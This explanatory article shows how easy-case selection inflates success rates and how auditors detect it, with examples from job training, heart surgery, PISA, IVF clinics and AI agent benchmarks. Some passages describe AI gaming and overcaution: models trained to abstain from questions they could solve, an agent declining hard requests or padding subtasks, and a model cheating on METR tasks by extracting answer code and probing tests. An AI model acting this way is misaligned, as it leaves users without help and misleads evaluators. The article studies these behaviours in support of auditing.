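# Detecting the selection of easy cases behind good scores: coverage, attempt-rate and case-mix audits

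## How easy cases can produce a good score

A success rate is the number of cases a provider handled successfully divided by the number it handled. Hospitals report such rates for surgery, job-training centres for trainees who find work, and companies that sell AI agents for customer requests that their software resolves. A provider can raise its rate by doing the work better, or by taking on easier cases and leaving the harder ones to somebody else or to nobody. The second method is called easy-input selection.

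Economists call the practice cream skimming, and much of their evidence comes from job training in the United States. Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011) explain in *The Performance of Performance Standards* that most federal standards measured training centres by trainees' employment and wages, not by how much the training had improved them. A centre could therefore score well by enrolling people who already had good prospects. In health care, the best-known scores are "report cards", which publish death rates after heart surgery by hospital or surgeon. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found in *Is More Information Better?* that report cards in New York and Pennsylvania shifted bypass surgery from sicker patients towards healthier ones.

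A provider can reach a 91% success rate through skill or by selecting easy cases. To tell which, an auditor has to find the cases that dropped out before the rate was calculated.

### Four stages and the ratios between them

A case is eligible if, under a rule fixed in advance, the provider should have been available to handle it. It is offered when it reaches the provider, attempted when the provider takes it on, and solved when the attempt succeeds. If a heart patient's doctor never refers her to a surgeon, her case is eligible but not offered. If the surgeon sees her but turns her away, her case is offered but not attempted.

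The ratios between the stages are:

- offered over eligible: the share of eligible cases that reach the provider at all;
- attempted over offered: the attempt rate;
- attempted over eligible: coverage, which equals the attempt rate when every eligible case reaches the provider;
- solved over attempted: success among attempted, the usual headline score;
- solved over eligible: success over eligible.

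They multiply along the chain:

success over eligible = coverage × success among attempted

A declined case is one that the provider was offered but did not attempt. The provider may refuse the case, passing it to nobody, or defer it to a person or another system. Exclusion, by contrast, removes a case from the score's denominator, whether or not anybody handled it.

Heckman and Smith (2011), in *Do the Determinants of Program Participation Data Provide Evidence of Cream Skimming?*, split entry into a US training programme into a chain of five steps: eligibility, awareness, application, acceptance and enrolment. The probability that a person takes part is the product of five conditional probabilities, one for each step. They point out that a characteristic can have strong effects at two steps that cancel out, and so seem to have no effect on participation overall. An auditor who compares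 only the start and end of the chain would miss these effects.

Intercom, which sells a customer-support agent called Fin, multiplies only two rates. According to its *Fin AI Agent automation rate*, an agent that takes part in 50% of eligible conversations and resolves 60% of those has an automation rate of 30%. Intercom also notes that if its software does not see a customer's full volume of support requests, the software counts Fin as having taken part in every eligible conversation it does see, which makes the automation rate equal to the resolution rate. The accuracy of a coverage figure therefore depends on how complete the list of eligible cases is.

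### A support agent with 1,000 requests

Suppose an AI support agent receives 1,000 eligible requests in a month: 600 easy, 300 medium and 100 hard. It solves 95% of the easy requests it attempts, 80% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. If it attempts everything, it solves 570 + 240 + 40 = 850 requests.

Now suppose it attempts all 600 easy requests but only 150 of the medium and 10 of the hard ones, and that the requests it attempts are typical of their class. It solves 570 + 120 + 4 = 694 of the 760 it attempts.

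| Requests attempted | Solved | Success among attempted | Coverage | Success over eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 850 | 85.0% | 100% | 85.0% |
| 600 easy, 150 medium, 10 hard | 694 | 91.3% | 76% | 69.4% |
| 600 easy only | 570 | 95.0% | 60% | 57.0% |

The headline score rises by 6.3 points, although the agent is no better at any class of request. The whole gain comes from the case mix, meaning how difficulty and other relevant features are distributed among the cases. Easy requests make up 60% of the requests the agent receives but 79% of those it attempts. It would have solved 156 of the 240 requests it declines.

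In general, attempting one more case raises the success rate among attempted cases only if the chance of solving that case is above the current average. At an average of 85%, a medium request with an 80% chance of success lowers the score. Once the agent declines some hard requests, the average rises and medium requests fall further below it. The incentive to decline harder cases ends only when the agent attempts just the easiest class, as in the last row of the table. Declining cases doesn't raise the success rate over eligible cases, because declined cases stay in the denominator.

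Declining a case is sometimes the right decision, for instance when a wrong answer would do more harm than a delay, so low coverage alone does not prove misconduct.

### Why a provider may select

Risk adjustment corrects a score for recorded differences in case mix. Dranove and colleagues give three reasons why a provider may still prefer easy cases after this adjustment.

Easy cases can produce a good score even after adjustment, partly because the provider knows more about each case than the adjustment records contain. Two patients may both have diabetes in the database while one has a much more severe form. A surgeon who accepts the milder case gets the same allowance for diabetes and a better chance of a good outcome. An AI support agent has a similar advantage when it processes the full text of a request and the auditor has only a category such as "billing". A hidden feature is a property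 that the provider can use but the auditor's records do not contain.

Weak providers have an additional reason to select easy cases, because they trail strong providers most on hard ones. Suppose a second support agent solves 94% of easy requests, 70% of medium ones and 15% of hard ones. It solves 789 of the full 1,000 requests, which puts it 6.1 points behind the first agent, but on easy requests alone it trails by one point. If it keeps to easy requests, it is hard to distinguish from the stronger agent. This argument depends on the quality gap being wider for hard cases. Dranove and colleagues cite circumstantial evidence of this for hospitals. Sicker patients are more willing to pay and to travel for a high-quality hospital, which suggests that they have more to gain from it.

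Caution alone can lead even a good provider to choose easy cases. Suppose that the adjustment for difficulty is right on average and sets the expected number of successes at 95 for 100 easy requests and at 40 for 100 hard ones. The standard deviation due to chance is about 2.2 successes for the easy requests and 4.9 for the hard ones. A provider with hard cases is therefore more likely to rank near the top or bottom. If ranking last ruins a reputation and ranking first brings only a modest benefit, the provider will prefer easy cases because their results vary less. Report cards often rest on small numbers of cases, which makes the problem worse. For an AI agent, the company that builds or configures it has the reputation to protect.

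Hospitals can have a financial reason to select easy cases even when no score is involved. Takahara (2016), in *Patient dumping, outlier payments, and optimal healthcare payment policy under asymmetric information*, models hospitals that receive a fixed payment for each diagnosis. The hospital observes how severe each patient's condition is, while the insurer knows only the probability that a patient is severe. When severe patients cost more than the payment covers, the private hospital has a reason to turn them away, and they end up at the public hospital. An auditor who finds that hard cases are missing therefore can't tell from that alone whether the motive was money or a better score. The public hospital would look worse on any score not adjusted for severity, even if its care were just as good.

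### Who does the selecting

The provider is only one of the parties who can change the case mix.

Clients' own choices affect which cases a provider receives. In the training programme that Heckman and Smith studied, eligibility rules and awareness of the programme both produced large differences in participation between groups. Legislators wrote the rules, and programme staff had at most limited control over who had heard of the programme. Heckman and Smith found evidence consistent with cream skimming at enrolment, where staff had most control, but they call it suggestive and warn against inferring strong effects merely from a comparison of eligible people with participants. Self-selection can also give good providers harder cases, for example if very sick patients seek out the best hospitals.

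Referrers can screen out hard cases before they reach the provider. Dranove and colleagues cite a 1996 survey by Schneider and Epstein in which 59% of cardiologists reported that report cards had made it harder to place severely ill candidates for bypass surgery. In the same survey, 63% of cardiac surgeons said they now accepted only healthier candidates. Other surveys found little effect on decisions. A cardiologist who expects a surgeon to refuse severely ill patients may stop referring them, and a log of the surgeon's refusals would not include those patients.

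Finally, the evaluator can raise a score by excluding cases from the denominator. Intercom changed its definitions of Fin's performance metrics in the summer of 2026. In *Update to Fin performance metrics*, Sher gives the example of a business with 1,000 conversations. Fin was active in 750 of them, had the opportunity to answer in 500, and resolved 250. The old definition gives a resolution rate of 250 out of 750, or 33%. The new one drops the 250 "constrained" conversations, in which Fin was active but had no opportunity to answer, and gives 250 out of 500, or 50%. The automation rate, 250 out of 1,000, is 25% under both definitions.

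Intercom says it made the change because the new rate better reflects what Fin does when it has the chance to answer. This is convincing for some exclusions, such as a customer who types "Hi" and leaves without asking anything. It is less convincing for conversations that a business's rules send straight to a human colleague, because the business may well write those rules for its most difficult topics. Intercom does keep the automation rate and shows businesses why each conversation was constrained, so anyone reading the dashboard can check the exclusions.

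Some exclusions barely change a score. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software-repair tasks, some of which fail for technical reasons, such as a test that needs network access. According to the *SWE-bench Verified* page by Epoch AI, a research organisation, OpenAI reported GPT-5 on 477 of the tasks and Anthropic reported Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, although later Anthropic releases used all 500. Epoch AI uses 484 and calculates that its exclusions would change one model's result from 59.9% to 59.8%. OpenAI left out 23 tasks, so its exclusions could have removed at most 23 failures, or 4.6% of the set. An auditor can compute this kind of bound whenever the evaluator states how many cases it removed.

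### Selection that nobody intended

A provider need not plan any of this. Training or tuning a system on a success rate can be enough.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, gave an early example of this with a simulated news recommender scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. Such a system can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience until the remaining users are easy to predict. The researchers then added an outer loop of tuning, which trained 20 copies in parallel and at intervals replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Although the performance measure stayed the same, accuracy rose faster, and users' interests and the make-up of the audience also drifted faster. The audience typically ended as a single type of user. The simulation was built to allow such drift, so it cannot show how common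 the effect is in commercial systems. It does show that selection can occur without leaving any refusals to count, because hard-to-predict users stop visiting.

A system that can decline questions can raise its score more directly. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a small language model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When a refusal also earned 0, the model refused 1.2% of questions; it was right on 55.9% of those it answered and on 55.2% of all questions. When a refusal earned 0.6, it refused 42.1%. Its success rate rose to 75.0% on the questions it answered and fell to 43.8% on all questions. Part of this change was a real benefit, since wrong answers fell from about 44 to about 14 per hundred questions, but correct answers also fell by about 11 per hundred. In a variant that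 skipped the preliminary training on example searches, a refusal reward of only 0.05 led the model to refuse 99.9% of questions.

Penalties for errors can have a similar effect. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer, subtracts λ points for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. If the chance of being right is q, answering earns q − λ(1 − q) on average, which is positive only when q is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 6, that threshold is about 86%. For the 1,000 requests, the best policy is then to answer only the easy ones, which earns 570 − 180 = 390 points. Answering everything earns 850 − 900 = −50, and refusing everything earns 0.

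Che and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training moves a model from answering everything towards answering nothing and skips the better policy. The decisions to answer different questions share parameters, so losses on hard questions also suppress answers to easy ones. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the model near its original behaviour. That penalty fails here because its effect on training and the reward's effect are both multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering, so both shrink as p approaches zero. Meanwhile, average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so a developer who watches only average reward sees improvement. The proof does not cover an ordinary transformer, the design behind current language models. In experiments, however, the rule took no more than ten training steps to stop a language model with 1.5 billion parameters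 from answering questions it could still solve.

### The question that each audit answers

| Audit | Question |
|---|---|
| Fixing the eligibility rule | Which cases should the score have counted? |
| Comparing eligible with handled cases | Are the cases that the provider handled easier than those it should have been available to handle? |
| Recording exclusions and refused offers | Which cases did a hospital or its evaluator leave out, and for what stated reason? |
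| Measuring refusals and abstentions | How often does an AI system decline, and on which inputs? |
| Comparing at equal difficulty | Does the provider still look better when both sides of the comparison have cases of the same difficulty? |
| Using assignments that the provider did not choose | How well does the provider do on cases that it had no hand in selecting? |
| Planting cases and simulated clients | Does the provider treat a hard case differently from an easy one when the auditor knows which is which? |
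| Testing for hidden features | Could selection on something outside the auditor's records explain the score? |
| Reviewing the declined cases | Did the provider decline these cases for the client's benefit or for the score's? |

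## Deciding which cases should have been counted

A provider that can shrink the number of eligible cases can raise both its coverage and its success rate over eligible cases, and an audit based on these two ratios will not detect this.

Someone has to write the rule for which cases count before anyone knows the outcomes, because afterwards it is too easy to find a reason to drop a case that went badly. The auditor then applies the rule to records that the scored party does not control, such as a school register or a company's ticket system. If the scored party keeps the only list, it can leave hard cases off.

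### PISA and its cap on exclusions

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests samples of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. OECD's *The PISA target population and the PISA samples* defines eligible students as those in grade 7 or above, at any type of school, who are between 15 years 3 months and 16 years 2 months old when testing begins, give or take a month. The definition excludes home-educated children.

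Some students cannot sit the test, so the rule permits exclusions, which OECD's *PISA 2025 Technical Standards* (2025) limits to 5% of the target population. Within that limit, less than 0.5% may be excluded because their schools are remote, very small or otherwise unworkable, less than 2% because every student in their school would qualify for exclusion, and less than 2.5% as individuals in other schools. A student with a cognitive, behavioural or emotional disability may be excluded only if qualified staff have confirmed the disability and the student cannot follow even the general instructions. A student may be excluded on grounds of language only if they are a non-native speaker with limited proficiency and less than a year of instruction in the language of the test.

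A cap on exclusions limits how far they can move the average. If schools leave out a share e of the students, and those students would have scored on average g points below the ones who took the test, the published average is too high by e × g. With a gap of 100 points, excluding 5% of students raises the average by 5 points, and excluding 23% raises it by 23.

Schools in Catalonia excluded 23% of the region's PISA sample in 2025 (591 of 2,545 students), according to Catalan News in *Incident in PISA tests mean Catalan results not comparable with other territories* (2026). The reasons were cognitive, behavioural or emotional disability for 493 students, language for 92 and physical disability for 6. The region's scores rose in all three subjects, while Spain's fell in mathematics and reading and barely changed in science.

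Catalan News' *PISA tests* (2026) gives the Catalan scores, which can be used to calculate how low the excluded students would have had to score for their exclusion to explain the whole rise. The calculation in the last column leaves out the survey's weights and the 5.6% of students Catalonia excluded in 2022.

| Subject | Catalonia 2022 | Catalonia 2025 | Gap that would cancel the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
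| Mathematics | 469 | 474 | 22 points |
| Reading | 462 | 473 | 47 points |
| Science | 477 | 502 | 108 points |

For comparison, the most advantaged quarter of Spanish students outscored the least advantaged quarter by 71 points in science. Gaps of 22 or 47 points are plausible for students whom schools judged unable to take the test, so the exclusions may account for all of the rises in mathematics and reading. The rise in science is harder to explain this way, but nobody can tell how much of it is real because the excluded students have no scores.

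Catalonia had a written rule, fixed in advance, and an outside contractor drew the sample of schools. But schools decided at the time of the test which sampled students to leave out, and nobody checked their decisions beforehand. Catalan News' *PISA errors were 'serious and unacceptable', Catalan president says* (2026) reports that the documents schools received at a briefing in March 2025 did not mention the 5% limit on exclusions. On 9 May, a week before testing ended, Spain's national evaluation institute warned the Catalan assessment council that exclusions were over the limit and asked it to remind schools, but an investigation could not establish whether the reminder reached them. The Catalan president attributed the episode to errors of interpretation and oversight, and to information that officials failed to pass on. A cap on exclusions therefore needs someone who counts them during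 testing and has the authority to act.

The note on Spain in the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* (2026) does not report Catalonia's results separately and warns that high exclusions "most likely result in upward bias". It accepts the results for Spain as a whole, where exclusions reached 7.9%. Scotland's rate was almost the same, and according to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*, about a quarter of the participants that the OECD reviewed exceeded the limit on exclusions.

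Exceeding the exclusion limit does not show that anyone was trying to raise the score, though the effect on the average is the same whatever the motive. Ara's *The alteration of the PISA sample in Catalonia* (2026) reports that Denmark excluded 11% of its students in 2022, partly because more of them had been diagnosed with dyslexia and used electronic reading aids that the test could not accommodate.

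### Fertility clinics

In a cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a doctor stimulates the ovaries and collects eggs, a laboratory fertilises them, and the doctor transfers an embryo to the womb. A cycle can stop at any of these steps, for example because no embryo develops. A clinic that reports live births per transfer leaves out every cycle that stopped before a transfer, and patients with poor prospects account for a disproportionate share of those cycles.

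Success rates per cycle started and per transfer can move in opposite directions. Gleicher, Mochizuki and Barad (2021), in *Time associations between U.S. birth rates and add-Ons to IVF practice*, examined American cycles that used the patient's own fresh eggs. Between 2005 and 2016, live births per cycle started fell from 27.8% to 22.2%, while live births per transfer rose from 34.5% to 36.3%.

Part of the difference comes from clinics that freeze all the embryos from a cycle and transfer them later. By 2016 such cycles made up a quarter of the American total. Some of them led to births that the fresh-cycle figures do not include, so the fall per cycle started overstates the decline in success. Freezing also lets a clinic select its cases, because the cycles of patients with poor prospects drop out of the per-transfer rate if it freezes their embryos. Gleicher and colleagues cite an analysis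 of the ten American clinics that made most use of freezing, which found that they were more likely to freeze embryos for such patients. These clinics had exceptionally high live birth rates per transfer, but their rates per cycle started were below the median of the roughly 500 clinics that reported.

In *CDC-reported assisted reproductive technology live-birth rates may mislead the public*, Kushnir, Choi and colleagues found that the US government's 2014 report on fertility clinics had left out 35,406 cycles, 19.2% of the total.

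The denominator can also change whether a treatment appears to work. *Conflicting Conclusions in PGT-A* (Pasotti, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven studies of a genetic test that clinics use to choose which embryos to transfer. In the four studies that counted from the start of the cycle or the collection of eggs, 54.7% of cases with the test and 54.0% without it led to a live birth, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the seven that counted transfers, the figures were 52.7% and 37.9%. The review attributes the conflict to the denominator. This is plausible because a patient whose embryos all fail the test never has a transfer, so she is not counted in those seven studies. But the two groups contain different studies with different patients, so the denominator may not explain the whole difference. A better comparison would calculate both rates from the same patients.

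Success per cycle started can be higher than success per transfer. *Unexplained infertility categorization based on female laparoscopy and total motile sperm count* reports 721 cycles that led to 788 transfers and 273 live births, which is 37.9% per cycle but 34.6% per transfer. Some cycles produced enough embryos for a second or third transfer. If the first transfer fails and the second leads to a birth, the per-cycle rate counts one success in one cycle, while the per-transfer rate counts one success in two transfers.

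Gleicher and colleagues want registries to follow each cycle until it has no embryos left to transfer. *Effect of Embryo Banking on U.S. National Assisted Reproductive Technology* approximates this by dividing all the live births in a year, from fresh and thawed embryos alike, by the number of ovarian stimulations that clinics began. Neither method counts patients who are refused treatment before they start a cycle, and *Public reporting of IVF outcomes influences medical decision-making and physician training* suggests that clinicians who worry about their published rates may refuse patients with poor prospects.

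### What counts as one case for an AI agent

PISA can begin from school registers, and a fertility registry can begin from a medical procedure with a clear start. An AI agent receives an open-ended stream of messages, and someone has to decide where one case ends and the next begins. The main candidates are:

- a request: a single message that asks for something;
- a session: one continuous conversation;
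- a ticket: one problem that a client wants solved, however many conversations it takes;
- a subtask: one of the steps into which the agent or its operator divides the work.

Suppose 100 clients each bring one problem to a support agent. It solves 70 at the first request. Another 10 clients ask twice without success, come back the next day and get a solution at the third request. Ten more ask three times in one session and give up. The last 10 ask once, get an answer and leave without saying whether it helped. The agent divides each solved problem into two subtasks and completes both, while it divides each of the others into five and completes four.

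| Unit of count | Successes | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 80 | 140 | 57.1% |
| Session | 80 | 110 | 72.7% |
| Ticket | 80 | 100 | 80.0% |
| Ticket, silent clients left out | 80 | 90 | 88.9% |
| Ticket, silent clients counted as solved | 90 | 100 | 90.0% |
| Subtask | 240 | 260 | 92.3% |

The agent did the same work in every row. For most audits the ticket is the best unit, because it corresponds to what the client wanted and the agent has the least influence over the number of tickets. Subtasks are the worst, because an agent that writes its own plan can add trivial steps and complete them. Even when the unit is the ticket, the rule has to settle several other decisions in advance.

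Retries should count as part of the original ticket. The rule might cover any client who raises the same problem again within seven days. Without such a window, an agent can close a ticket after a poor answer, record a success and then receive the same problem as a new case. The number of attempts should be recorded in its own column, because a client who had to ask three times got worse service than one who asked once. Someone other than the agent should judge whether two requests concern the same problem.

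The auditor should count tickets as the clients opened them. If an agent splits a ticket, the original still counts as one case, and it succeeds only if the client gets everything they asked for. If ten clients report the same fault and the agent merges their reports into one ticket that it fails to solve, the auditor should count ten failures rather than one.

Abandoned sessions should stay in the denominator. A client who leaves may have found the answer or lost patience, and the record often does not show which. The auditor can report a range by counting these clients first as failures and then as successes, which gives 80% to 90% in the example. If the range is too wide to be useful, contacting a random sample of the clients who left will narrow it.

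### Three denominators for the same agent

After settling the unit, the auditor has to decide where the cases come from. The support agent from the previous section declined most of its harder requests and solved 694 of 1,000. Suppose each request is a separate ticket, the company had 1,600 such requests that month, and 600 of them went straight to human staff. Suppose also that, according to the vendor's documentation, the 900 easy and medium requests are within the agent's scope.

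| Denominator | Cases | Solved by the agent | Success rate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 1,000 | 694 | 69.4% | Requests that clients or routing rules sent elsewhere |
| Requests within declared scope | 900 | 690 | 76.7% | Whatever the author of the scope left out, here the hard requests |
| All such work in the organisation | 1,600 | 694 | 43.4% | Work that nobody recorded |

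Requests received are the easiest cases to count. Counting them is enough to reveal refusals, but not selection that happens earlier, for instance through routing rules.

Declared scope seems the fairest basis, since nobody expects a billing agent to give legal advice, but the vendor usually writes the scope. If the vendor narrows it to easy requests, the agent solves 570 of 600, or 95%, the same score it would get by refusing everything else. An auditor who uses this denominator should fix a dated version of the scope before the period begins and have someone who has not seen the outcomes decide which requests fall inside it. The auditor should also report the number of requests outside the scope, so that readers can see how much work was excluded.

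Counting all such work in the organisation is the most demanding option and the hardest for a vendor to influence. Health researchers do something similar when they count everyone who had a heart attack, including patients who never had surgery. The list of cases can come from the ticket system, the code repository or the phone log, as long as these also record the work that people handled. The resulting success rate will look low, partly because it counts work that no sensible manager would give to the agent. The rate is therefore better for measuring coverage and noticing changes in it than for judging the quality of the agent's work.

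This is also the only one of the three that can detect work users have stopped sending. Suppose the agent attempts everything and solves 850 of its 1,000 requests. Clients with hard problems learn that it usually fails to solve them and start phoning instead. The agent now receives 900 requests and solves 810, so its success rate rises from 85% to 90%. Its coverage of the requests it receives is still 100%, and the 100 missing requests appear only in the phone log.

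### Developers who withheld their tasks

In an experiment on AI coding tools, users held back tasks for the opposite reason, because they expected the AI to do well. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, described the problem in February 2026. Its earlier study, which used data from February to June 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). A new round began in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, and covered more than 800 tasks.

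The developers chose their own tasks and described each one before a random draw determined whether they could use AI for it. METR compared how long the tasks took with and without AI allowed.

| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers from the original study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Newly recruited developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates point to a saving, but both intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because some tasks and developers never reached the random draw. When it surveyed the developers, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. The tasks with the most to gain were therefore the most likely to be missing. The most enthusiastic developers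 were also more likely to be missing, because more of them refused to take part in a study that would make them do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks developers submitted, but it cannot correct for their choice of which tasks to submit. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This is a separate problem that arose after assignment, so it undermines the comparison itself. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

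The size of the bias is unknown. METR says the selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias. The pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. If half of the tasks and developers were missing, and the missing ones resembled those with the largest savings, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD offers this as a rough illustration and says it cannot correct for unobserved tasks.

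METR is considering several new designs, including one in which the researchers set the tasks. That would give the study a known denominator, but it would lose the realism of letting developers work on their own projects. A company that audits an agent can get a denominator more easily by taking the list of tasks from its issue tracker, which includes them whether or not anybody gave them to the agent.

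### Exclusions that the evaluator makes

An evaluator's own exclusions can change a score by a few percentage points. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) left out 23 of the 500 software-repair problems in SWE-bench Verified and reported 74.9% for GPT-5 and 69.1% for OpenAI's older model o3 on the remaining 477. Counting the omitted problems as failures would lower the scores to about 71.5% and 65.9%, while counting them as successes would raise GPT-5's to about 76.1%.

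The omission barely affects the comparison between the two models, because both skipped the same problems. It matters more for comparisons between companies. A rival that solved 73% of all 500 problems would rank below GPT-5 on its reported score of 74.9% but above it if the 23 omitted problems counted as failures, which lowers GPT-5 to 71.5%. OpenAI left them out because they did not run reliably on its systems, which is a respectable reason, and it published the full list. Counting all 23 as failures is a worst case and probably too harsh.

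OpenAI has since stopped using the test. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve, at least 59% of which had tests that reject correct solutions. That is a good reason to abandon a benchmark but a poor basis for removing individual problems from it, because the auditors looked only at problems that a model had trouble with. Deleting the faulty ones would remove mostly failures, while problems with tests so lax that wrong solutions pass would stay in. A fair clean-up would check every problem, or a random sample, regardless of who had solved it.

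The treatment of disputed results had a far larger effect in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to uncover the tests that would grade it.

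METR had to decide what to do with these runs. The options are the same as for OpenAI's 23 problems.

| Treatment of the disputed cases | GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval for the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 71.5% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 74.9% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | about 76.1% | over 270 hours | not given |

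Leaving out the cheating runs multiplies the estimate by six, so it is not the neutral compromise it may look like. The interval also becomes so wide because this removes all the data for several of the long tasks most useful to METR for estimating a horizon of this length. Discarding a run treats the task as if the model had never attempted it, when the model had the chance to solve it honestly and cheated instead.

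METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. That rule existed before the evaluation, so nobody could choose among the three results after seeing them. However, a model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly gets no credit for that ability, so the 11.3 hours measured under this rule may be too low. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

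## Comparing the eligible population with the cases handled

With a fixed list of eligible cases, an auditor can check whether the cases the provider handled were easier than the rest. The comparison doesn't require a record of refusals, and it works even when hard cases never reached the provider, as long as they are on the list.

### How to make the comparison

The audit begins by measuring difficulty from information that existed before anyone decided whether to take the case, because later records depend partly on how the provider handled it. For an AI support agent, the number of messages in a conversation is a poor measure, since a bad answer to an easy question can lead to a long conversation. The client's first message is a better basis, as is the time staff spent on similar requests before the company had the agent. Anyone who rates the requests should not know which ones the agent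 attempted.

The auditor then compares eligible with attempted cases, one feature at a time. For the support agent that attempted 760 of 1,000 requests, the result is:

| Class of request | Share of eligible requests | Share of attempted requests | Coverage of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 78.9% | 100% |
| Medium | 30% | 19.7% | 50% |
| Hard | 10% | 1.3% | 10% |

A class's share of attempted requests divided by its share of eligible requests equals its coverage divided by overall coverage. For hard requests, both ratios are 0.13. An auditor who has both sets of shares and the overall coverage of 76% can therefore calculate each class's coverage, even if the vendor kept no log of refusals.

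Features often overlap, so the third step is to model the probability that the provider attempts a case. Suppose the agent seldom attempts requests in languages other than English, and these requests also tend to be harder. A comparison of one feature at a time would suggest that the agent avoids hard requests, even if only the language matters. A logistic regression can separate the two:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × difficulty + c × English

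Here P is the probability that the agent attempts a request, and "English" is 1 for requests in English and 0 for others. A negative b means that, among requests in the same language, the agent attempts the harder ones less often. The auditor should report the gap with and without language in the model. If the vendor restricted the agent to English because other languages lowered its score, a model that includes language would hide the selection.

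The last step is to compare the gap over time or between providers. Some gap is normal, so it is more informative to check whether the gap widened after scores became public, and whether it also widened where nobody published scores.

### Why heart-attack patients are a useful comparison

Dranove and colleagues made this comparison for bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates in December 1990 and surgeons' in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The researchers used records from 1987 to 1994 from Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. The records covered about 1.77 million heart-attack patients and 970,000 bypass patients.

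Surgeons can choose their bypass patients because the great majority of these operations are planned. Hospitals have little choice about heart-attack patients, since a heart attack is an emergency. Patients who survive its first moments generally go to hospital and almost always stay at the first one they reach. Report cards could therefore change who had bypass surgery without changing who was in hospital with a heart attack. The two groups also overlap enough to make the comparison relevant. In 1994, 16% of elderly heart-attack patients had bypass surgery within a year, and these patients made up about a quarter of elderly bypass patients.

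Dranove and colleagues measured difficulty by each patient's hospital spending and days in hospital in the year before admission. A surgeon deciding whether to operate can't alter either figure. But the measure is coarse. About 71% of the heart-attack patients had no hospital spending in that year, so it can't distinguish degrees of illness among them.

Average prior spending changed as follows between 1990 and 1994:

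| Patients | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states | Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | +8.5% | +9.4% | +8.6% |
| Bypass surgery | −7.0% | +0.1% | −1.6% |

Heart-attack patients became more expensive at about the same rate everywhere. Bypass patients in the two states with report cards became healthier by this measure, and the change was 7.1 points larger than in all other states. This calculation, called a difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in states without report cards from the change in states with them.

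The full analysis does the same with a regression, in which each observation is one hospital in one year:

ln(h) = A(state) + B(year) + g·Z + p·L + q·N + e

- h is the average prior illness of the hospital's bypass patients.
- A(state) absorbs permanent differences between states, and B(year) absorbs changes common to the whole country.
- Z describes the hospital: its size, ownership, rural or urban location and whether it is a teaching hospital.
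- L is 1 when a report card is in force in the state and 0 otherwise.
- N is the number of hospitals in the state, together with its square and cube.
- e is the error.

The effect of report cards is p. If p is negative, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier relative to the trend elsewhere.

### What changed after the report cards

Bypass patients' prior illness fell by 3.7% to 5.3% relative to other states. The range comes from using two measures of illness and two possible starting dates for New York, 1991 and 1993. The design assumes no change among heart-attack patients, but the same regression for them gave increases of 1.1% to 3.4%, only one of which was statistically significant. These increases do not explain the fall among bypass patients, because if heart-attack patients were becoming sicker, bypass patients should have become sicker too.

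Almost all of the fall occurred at non-teaching hospitals, where bypass patients' prior illness dropped by 11% to 19%. It stayed roughly constant at teaching hospitals.

A second set of regressions covered individual heart-attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. These regressions allowed the effect of report cards to differ for the 29% of patients who had been in hospital during the previous year. Angioplasty, which appears in the table, is an alternative to surgery in which doctors widen an artery with a balloon.

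| Outcome within a year of the heart attack | Change for patients with no earlier admission | Change for patients with an earlier admission |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery | +0.8 to +1.4 points | −0.1 to +0.2 points |
| Angioplasty | −1.7 to −1.0 points | −1.7 to −1.5 points |
| Readmission with heart failure | −0.2 points | +2.1 points |
| Readmission with another heart attack | −0.1 points | +0.4 points |

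The additional bypass operations all went to healthier patients. For angioplasty, only the fall among sicker patients was consistently significant. Both groups also waited longer, with fewer patients having angioplasty or a diagnostic heart catheter within a day of admission.

Report cards seem to have had one benefit, helping sick patients find good hospitals. Prior illness varied 2% to 5% less among heart-attack patients within each hospital, and teaching hospitals received sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues interpret this as better matching of patients to hospitals. They could not observe hospital quality, so they used teaching status as a rough substitute.

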